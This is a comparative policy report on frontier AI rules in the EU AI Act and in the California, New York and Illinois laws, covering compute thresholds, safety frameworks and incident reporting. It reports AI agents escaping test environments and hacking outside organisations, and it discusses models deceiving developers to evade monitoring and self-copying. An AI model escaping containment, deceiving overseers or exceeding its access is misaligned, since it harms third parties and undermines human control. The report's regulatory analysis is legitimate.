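# Frontier AI rules in the EU, the United States and Asia: how they differ and whether they can be harmonised

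## What are frontier AI rules, and what does it mean to harmonise them?

Frontier AI rules are the laws, government orders and voluntary commitments that apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering medical questions, and the frontier is what the best of them can do at a given time. Nearly all of the rules date from 2023 or later. Each government wrote its own, but developers usually offer the same model in many countries, so one model can fall under several sets of requirements. Harmonising the rules means making them the same, or nearly the same, across jurisdictions.

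Defining which models the rules should cover is hard. The voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), which leading developers made at a summit in Seoul, cover models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". *Recital 111* of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, defines "high-impact capabilities" in almost the same words. A relative definition never goes out of date, but a developer planning a model a year ahead cannot tell from it whether the law will apply, and a regulator cannot tell without testing the finished model. Legislators therefore wanted a numerical threshold.

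### Training compute as a proxy

The number they chose is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which people often mistake for a measure of speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take some 5,300 chips ten weeks, and reaching the 10^26 threshold common in US texts would take ten times as many chips. Chips run below their top speed in real training, so the actual number needed is higher.

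Compute gives some indication of a model's capability because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that as developers spend more compute on training, a model's prediction error falls by a fairly predictable amount. Lower error tends to bring stronger abilities. Compute also has administrative advantages. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing trade secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also leaves small firms alone. Heim and Koessler added that the measure is hard to dodge, since a developer who trains with less compute generally gets a weaker model, but of their arguments this one has held up least well.

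One problem with a fixed threshold is that better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute each year, so the threshold starts to miss models as capable as those it once caught. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes these efficiency gains as the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of regulation. Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing, so the same threshold also catches more and more models. The research group Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by about mid-2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. These two trends are reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions, and Heim and Koessler conceded that the right direction is not obvious.

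Distillation is a more direct way to stay below the compute threshold. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the ability for a fraction of the compute. Recital 111 counts computation spent on generating synthetic training data, but it does not mention the computation used to train the larger model. New York's legislators included distilled models in an earlier version of their bill, probably with the cheap Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in mind, but later removed them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks up to June 2026, points out that naming distillation would not have helped if another technique produced small, powerful models.

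A model can also gain ability after its main training run. Heim and Koessler reported that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model, usually took around 1% of the original compute, while improvements made after the main run could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model can also perform better by using more compute while it answers, either to reason at length or to make many attempts and keep the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that none of the threshold regimes he surveyed attaches any obligation to this "inference" compute. His example is a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it computes heavily while answering. These figures are illustrative, but there is also practical evidence. Epoch AI normally estimates undisclosed training compute from benchmark scores,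 but it stopped doing so for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 because inference compute makes the relationship between the two less clear.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes scoring a model by a weighted sum of the logarithms of its training compute and its inference compute. This score would be a better proxy than training compute alone, but a worse legal trigger, because nobody could fix it in advance. How much a model computes per answer depends on settings that users and developers can change after release.

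Outsiders also struggle to check a model's training compute. Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimates miss the true value by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its mid-2025 list put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but CSIS, citing Epoch's data as of May 2026, counts it among three models above 10^26. A law with a 10^26 threshold would cover GPT-4.5 only if the higher figure is right.

How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. The researcher Sara Hooker called hard-coded compute thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. Heim and Koessler replied that regulators should use them only as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and should base developers' obligations on tests of the models themselves. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same view. If the threshold is only a filter, catching a harmless model just creates some paperwork. Missing a dangerous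 one is worse, and using the threshold as a filter does not solve that problem. The EU tries to address it in *Article 51* of the AI Act by treating the number as a presumption. The European Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, and it must amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary. The United States has gone further. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, contains no compute figure and leaves the National Security Agency to decide, from classified tests of cyber ability, which models count as "covered frontier models".

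### The risks

Most of the harms in question have not happened yet. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) named three in its definition of a potentially dangerous model. One was that the model might make it much easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The order set a compute threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data than for other models.

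A model might also automatically find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets. This risk has materialised faster than the others. In April 2026 the US developer Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could identify thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. According to CSIS, that led a deregulatory White House to consider government review of models before release.

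The third risk listed in the order is loss of control, in which a model evades human oversight through deception or concealment. Recital 110 of the AI Act adds the risk of models copying themselves or training other models.

US state laws go little further than this list, but the EU does. Developers can show that they meet the Act's duties by following its voluntary Code of Practice, which lists four risks they must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Three match the American ones and the fourth is harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and the recital mentions discrimination and disinformation. The scale of harm also differs, as the current US bills measure catastrophe in dozens of casualties or more than $1 billion of damage, while in the EU one person's death can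 be a "serious incident".

### What a regulator can require

The available tools run from light to heavy. What changes down the list is mainly who judges whether a model is safe enough.

| Tool | What it involves | Who judges safety |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer publishes a safety framework (how it assesses severe risks, where its thresholds lie, what it does when a model reaches them) and, with each new model, a transparency report on uses, limits and risks | The developer, in public view |
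| Incident reporting | The developer tells an authority about defined harmful events within a deadline | The developer, until something goes wrong |
| Testing | The developer, a government body or an independent third party tests the model for dangerous abilities | Whoever runs and reads the tests |
| Audit | An outsider checks whether the developer follows the law and its own safety framework | The developer, under outside scrutiny |
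| Licensing | The developer needs official permission to train or release a model | The government, in advance |
| Market ban | An authority blocks or withdraws a model | The government, at any time |

All nine frameworks that CSIS compared provide for a published safety framework, risk assessment and mitigation. There is less agreement on other requirements. California and New York each dropped compulsory outside checks from a draft before the final text, while Illinois kept them. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Its successors left that out, but Chee (2026) reports in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms* that US lawmakers were debating a "kill switch" again by September 2026.

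Hardly anyone proposes full licensing. Executive Order 14409 states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. But according to CSIS, ten days after the president signed it, the federal government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from Mythos and a sister model, Fable. A government can therefore exercise the kind of control in the table's last row without having adopted the measures in the rows above it.

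### Harmonisation, mutual recognition and interoperability

People use "harmonisation" loosely for anything that reduces friction between legal systems. This section distinguishes three such arrangements, all of which exist in the regulation of medicines.

Harmonisation in the strict sense means making the requirements themselves the same. Since 1990, regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States have written common technical guidelines through a body now called the International Council for Harmonisation. A company testing a drug's shelf life can follow one protocol for temperature, humidity and duration in all three markets.

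Under mutual recognition, each side accepts the other's checks. For example, the EU and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, so a plant in Ireland need not undergo two similar inspections. This requires trust, which took years to build. The two sides first signed an agreement in 1998, but the FDA didn't finish recognising all the member states' inspectorates for human medicines until 2019.

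Interoperability requires less of legislators because the rules stay different, but companies can use the same evidence to comply with several of them. Drug companies, for example, arrange their applications in a shared format, the Common Technical Document, and submit largely the same file to the FDA and the European authorities. The regulators then decide separately under their own laws, and sometimes reach different answers.

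Carried over to frontier AI, harmonisation would mean one threshold or one incident deadline in Brussels and Sacramento. Mutual recognition would mean that the EU accepted an audit made under Illinois law. With interoperability, a developer could write one safety framework and file it everywhere, provided it contained whatever the most demanding regulator wanted to see. (An EU "harmonised standard" is something narrower, a European technical standard written at the Commission's request.)

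### A common origin

The rules resemble one another partly because they were developed at around the same time. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans, security measures and the results of adversarial safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The order did not require developers to get permission to train or release models. Two days later, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and governments, including the United States, China and the EU, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic harm, as ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reported.

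The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, focused on companies rather than governments. Sixteen developers, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each promised to assess its models for severe risks, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, to explain how it would stay below them, and not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep it below them. The signatories also promised to publish these plans, except for sensitive information, and to say what part outsiders play in checking them. The commitments contain no compute figure, let each company set its own risk thresholds and provide no penalty. Compliance has been patchy. CSIS cites a public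 tracker that gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

Trump rescinded Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The order's threshold had already served as a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, and most US state bills still use it. CSIS attributes the similarity between European and American rules to a small group of companies, academics and campaigners who worked on several texts at once, and doubts that either side exported its model to the other. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in this group, backed California's S.B. 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice.

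The EU now has a binding law, which the Commission's AI Office enforces against developers of frontier models. The United States has no comprehensive federal statute, so California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, while the federal government relies on voluntary testing. Asia has no common approach. China requires developers to register many AI services before launch, while Singapore relies mostly on voluntary guidance.

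## What does the EU require of frontier developers?

The EU's rules for frontier developers make up one short chapter of the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of the Act regulates AI systems, finished products such as software that ranks job applicants, according to their use. Chapter V covers the general-purpose models on which companies build such products. Its duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties only on 2 August 2026.

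### Basic duties for all general-purpose models

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That is hard to measure, so under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Some 53 of Nvidia's A100 chips running at full speed for ten weeks would reach that figure, so the category includes models from many companies far from the frontier. A model that only transcribes speech does not count, however much compute its training took. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible as a developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

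Article 53 of the Act sets the basic duties. The developer must document how it trained and tested the model and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. It must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and must publish a summary of the training content using the AI Office's template. Developers who release a model openly under a free licence are exempt from the duties to document the model and inform companies that build on it, unless it poses systemic risk. Article 54 also requires developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

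### Additional duties for models with systemic risk

A model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold is presumed to be a general-purpose model with systemic risk, a category with stricter rules. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Because developers plan their compute in advance, the notice can be due before training ends.

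A developer can use the notice to contest the classification. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog, the developer must show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk despite the compute used. When the Commission designates a model below the threshold, it uses criteria in an annex to the Act, including the model's size, abilities and number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users there. This gives the Commission a way to designate a widely used distilled model.

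Article 55 adds four duties. The developer must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

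The article does not specify which tests to run, how much risk is too much or how many days a developer has to report an incident. It also does not require the developer to wait for anyone's approval. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president in charge of technology, said in July 2026, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, that advanced models must undergo evaluation before they reach the EU market. The developer carries out that evaluation and decides whether the result is good enough.

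### How the Code of Practice works

The Code of Practice sets out a procedure for meeting these general duties. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies, researchers and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

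A signatory starts by writing a safety framework. It must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before releasing the model, and it must give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework has to explain how the signatory will identify and measure risks, who in the company is responsible for them, and when during training it will run lighter tests to see whether the model is becoming dangerous. These tests could be triggered by a certain amount of compute or a new stage of development. The signatory must review the framework at least once a year.

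The developer next assesses the four compulsory risks and any other systemic risks it finds. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the model could cause harm, then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests must try to bring out the model's full ability, using the tools and computing resources that a realistic attacker would have. They therefore take into account inference compute, which the threshold leaves out.

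Developers use the results to place a model in a risk tier. Each tier starts at a level where the developer judges the risk to have changed. Developers must define tiers in measurable terms, mainly by what the model can do. In cybersecurity, for example, one tier might begin where a model can help a skilled attacker work faster, and the next where it can break into a well-defended network on its own. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. In its framework, the developer must describe the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when its models will reach the next one.

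The developer may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin for error in the tests and for safeguards that fail. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. This is the closest the EU's rules come to a safety limit, but each developer defines its own risk tiers and decides what is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge a weak tier, but the Code contains no numerical threshold it could cite.

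A separate commitment covers security against theft. The developer must say which attackers its defences should stop, and must include outside criminals and its own staff. The commitment does not apply if a model is less capable than one whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) anyone can already download.

### The model report and outside testing

The signatory must give the AI Office a model report by the day of release. The report describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and explains why the signatory considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must include random samples of the model's answers in the main tests, so that officials see more than a score. A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it submits an interim one on time. The signatory must update the report at least every six months for the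 most capable models on the market.

Unlike a transparency report, the model report goes to the regulator. Developers publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so EU officials may learn much more about a model than outside researchers do.

The Code also requires independent external evaluators to test the model before release, with two exceptions. A developer can skip this step if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable. It can also do so if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

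The exception for similar models is reasonable for small updates, since few developers would release minor improvements if each needed a full outside review. The exception for when no outside evaluator is available could matter more at the frontier. Few organisations can test a model for bioweapons knowledge or advanced hacking skills, and the developer has considerable influence over whether one is available because it sets the timetable and the terms of access. After release, signatories must also give some independent researchers free access to their models, and must not sue them for testing in good faith.

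### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Code replaces the Act's "without undue delay" with fixed periods. The clock starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Type of harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
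| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

While the incident is ongoing, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The deadlines seem to be ordered by how fast the harm can spread while officials wait, which would explain why a power cut must be reported sooner than a death. An attack on a power grid or a stolen model can affect many more people within days, while a single death usually calls for a careful inquiry into whether the model caused it.

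### Signatories and non-signatories

In August 2025, the Commission published a list of about two dozen companies that had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond what the Act required. No Chinese developer was on that first list.

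A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Under Article 55, a developer that neither follows an approved code nor complies with a European harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta, which refused to sign, can therefore choose its own methods, but it will probably have to justify them by comparison with the Code.

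Following a harmonised standard would create a legal presumption that a developer meets the duties the standard covers, but signing the Code does not. Signatories mainly gain predictability, since the Commission has said it will focus on whether they keep to the Code. The Commission must also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has powers over models that national regulators lack. The Commission normally begins by requesting documents and information under Article 91. If the answers do not settle whether the developer complies, or if there are signs of a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of scientists that advises the AI Office can prompt an evaluation by issuing a formal alert. The evaluators can demand access through the model's ordinary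 programming interface or at deeper levels, including its source code.

Under Article 93 the Commission can then tell the developer to comply with its duties or, if an evaluation has raised serious concerns, to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The developer can offer binding commitments instead.

Article 101 sets fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, giving misleading answers, ignoring a measure or refusing access to a model. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce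 or increase the fine.

The AI Office may not have enough staff to use these powers. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that the office's unit for evaluating the most advanced models employed 36 people. In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned that the office's resources were not growing as fast as its tasks. The Next Web also reported that the office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Virkkunen said that such access would become mandatory, where necessary, once the new powers took effect, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news service Agence Europe.

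Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Commission was adding 38 more people to the AI Office to monitor AI companies and had set up a tool for whistleblowers. Virkkunen said a separate effort to expand the EU's capacity to test models, especially in cybersecurity, should be operational by 2027. Until then, the AI Office will depend heavily on what developers and outside evaluators tell it.

### What the digital omnibus postponed

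In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI. Its best-known change delayed the main duties for "high-risk" AI systems, the category for products used in sensitive areas. The delay does not apply to frontier models. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that form part of regulated products such as medical devices. The lawmakers explained that the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply the rules were not ready.

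The omnibus left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, along with the Commission's powers over models in Articles 91 to 93 and the fines in Article 101, so developers of frontier models gained no extra time. It did make one change that affects the Code of Practice. The Commission can no longer approve a code through an implementing act, a formal legal decision that would have given the code general validity in the EU. Instead, the Commission only publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate. According to the regulation's preamble, the reason is that codes have "limited legal effect".

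Another amendment gave the AI Office more power over products built on frontier models. With some exceptions, it is now the only authority that supervises AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. OpenAI, for instance, makes both ChatGPT and the GPT models it runs on. For these systems, the AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, question staff and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The regulation doesn't give it these inspection powers over the models themselves, so it can inspect premises more easily when investigating ChatGPT than when investigating a GPT model.

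### The first enforcement test

The AI Office's first serious test began before it had its powers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. A few days later, on 31 July, Anthropic said that its own models had hacked three outside organisations during testing. These models were acting as agents, which can carry out many steps on a computer without a person directing each one. According to Fortune, political leaders were by then weighing control of the technology against leadership in the market.

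The AI Office began using its powers by sending requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. The testing company Nemko described requests to leading developers about how they protected their models from theft by people or other AI systems, and what access they gave outside evaluators. These questions closely follow the duties in Article 55 and would have been reasonable without any incident.

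The office then turned to the two breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In a speech in Dublin on the same day, 14 October, Virkkunen confirmed that the office had begun enforcing the rules, without naming any company. Five days earlier, she had told the AI Act's scientific panel that the requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The office was therefore treating containment as part of a developer's duty to secure its models, alongside protection against theft.

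On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, when Stanciuc (2026) summarised the report in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or accused either company of breaking the law.

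The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU. That matters because the Act defines systemic risk partly by its impact on the EU market. Timing could also be disputed, because the duties had applied for almost a year when the breaches took place, but the power to fine companies for breaking them began only afterwards.

### Does the Act cover testing before release?

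Both companies' strongest defence is that the agents escaped during tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* that the definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If a model under test is not yet legally a general-purpose model, Article 55 cannot apply to it. According to Constantin, lawyers raised this objection as soon as the requests became public.

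People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. The duty to notify the Commission can also arise before a model has finished training. Both requirements would be strange if nothing that happened before release could matter under the Act.

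The lawyers reply that the Act could simply mean that a developer must deal with those risks by the time it releases the model. A company that never released the model would then have no duty, even if the model had caused damage in the laboratory. The Commission has other arguments against the exemption that don't rely on the word "development", but they have gaps too.

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in "real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has described its tests as trials of this kind. An agent that escapes a simulated environment and breaks into a real company is acting in the real world, but the escape looks more like a failed laboratory test than a planned field trial.

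A developer's own use of a model can also count as placing it on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act exempts purely internal processes, unless the model has systemic risk. A frontier developer that uses an unreleased model in its own business in the EU may therefore already have placed it on the market. This would help the Commission if the agents had been doing ordinary company work, but it helps less with a safety test, particularly one that a San Francisco company ran outside the EU.

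The Commission may find it easier to rely on both companies' duties for the models they already sell in the EU, because those duties are not in doubt. If the model involved in a breach was already on the market, or was released there later, the AI Office can ask whether the developer's risk assessment took proper account of the breach. It can also ask whether the same security weaknesses affect released models. Both companies signed the Code, which commits them to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, and serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. The Code cannot extend the Act to activities that the Act excludes, but it makes it harder for a signatory to argue that a breach during development was outside the AI Office's remit.

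The outcome will affect more than these two cases. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission could now evaluate models before release. If the exemption is as broad as the lawyers say, the Commission could evaluate unreleased models only with the developer's consent. Officials would have full powers over a model once customers were using it, but few over a more capable successor still in the laboratory, where the summer's breaches began. Either company could challenge an adverse decision in the EU's courts, which would ultimately decide how far the exemption reaches.

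## What do California, New York and Illinois require?

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier developers, though only California's is in force so far. The three laws share most of their wording. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, on condition that legislators amend it. She approved the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026.

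### Which developers and risks the laws cover

GovBuddy's copy of California's *SB 53*, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define frontier models and their developers almost identically. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it later. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". Stricter duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

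When SB 53 passed, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). DeepSeek's models fell below it. Yet the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests frontier models by agreement with developers, had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

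The safety duties mostly concern "catastrophic risk". The laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from one of four kinds of behaviour by the model. Three are close to the risks in Biden's 2023 order: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of its developer or user. The fourth is an unsupervised act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

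A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The harm must also come from one incident, so thousands of small frauds committed with the same model would probably not meet the definition, however much they cost in total.

### What all frontier developers must do

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller company's report can be very short and need not address catastrophic risk. It gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer.

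The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

The main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers. A smaller company that hid an incident would break the law, but the attorney general could not fine it under those clauses.

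### What large developers must add

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it responds to incidents. The statutes list ten such topics but set no minimum standard for any of them. New York's wording is slightly more demanding, because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require only a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

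The duty to comply makes a company's own promises enforceable. If a developer commits in its framework to testing every model for bioweapons knowledge before release, skipping the test is a violation. But the developer can change the framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. Read literally, this means it could drop a test, release a model and publish the justification afterwards.

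In its transparency report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include this in the model card it already publishes. It may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

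The laws also cover models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use. State officials may therefore learn about a dangerous model before its release, while the AI Office's powers at that stage are disputed.

### Which incidents they must report

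The three laws define a critical safety incident the same way. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts.

A developer may have to report that a model deceived it to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one was hurt. The deception is reportable only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first, so two companies could see the same behaviour and only one might report it.

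California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. In Illinois, the period begins when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot postpone the deadline by prolonging its investigation. New York uses the same test but also lets the period begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, and its law does not specify which starting point prevails. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

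### How the three laws differ

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit in 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
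| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| General power to make new rules | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

The enacted Illinois text sets a 72-hour deadline, though some published accounts give the same 15 days as California. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, though other accounts give a later date. The statute sets no start date for its main duties and has no urgency clause, so it took effect under California's usual rule, on 1 January of the year after signing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the same date. The later dates may come from the state's own annual reports on incidents and whistleblowers, which begin only in 2027.

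Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and sets no later date for transparency reports. A large developer's report must summarise assessments made under its safety framework, but Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. Developers will probably use the framework they wrote for California.

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on company premises and take no copies. The audit report covers whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, any material deviations and the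 company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The state's right of access is also subject to redactions.

The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough or whether the model is safe, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. An audit should still catch a developer that promised a test and never ran it. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" without naming any.

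Of the three states, New York gives a regulator the most power. The new office is part of the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers, and large developers pay its costs. It can write rules to implement the law and add reporting duties, such as requiring more information after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power.

Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that names the company's owners and a contact for officials. Illinois copied this requirement. Neither statute lists grounds on which the state could refuse a statement, so the requirement only loosely resembles licensing. Failing to file carries a penalty of $1,000 a day.

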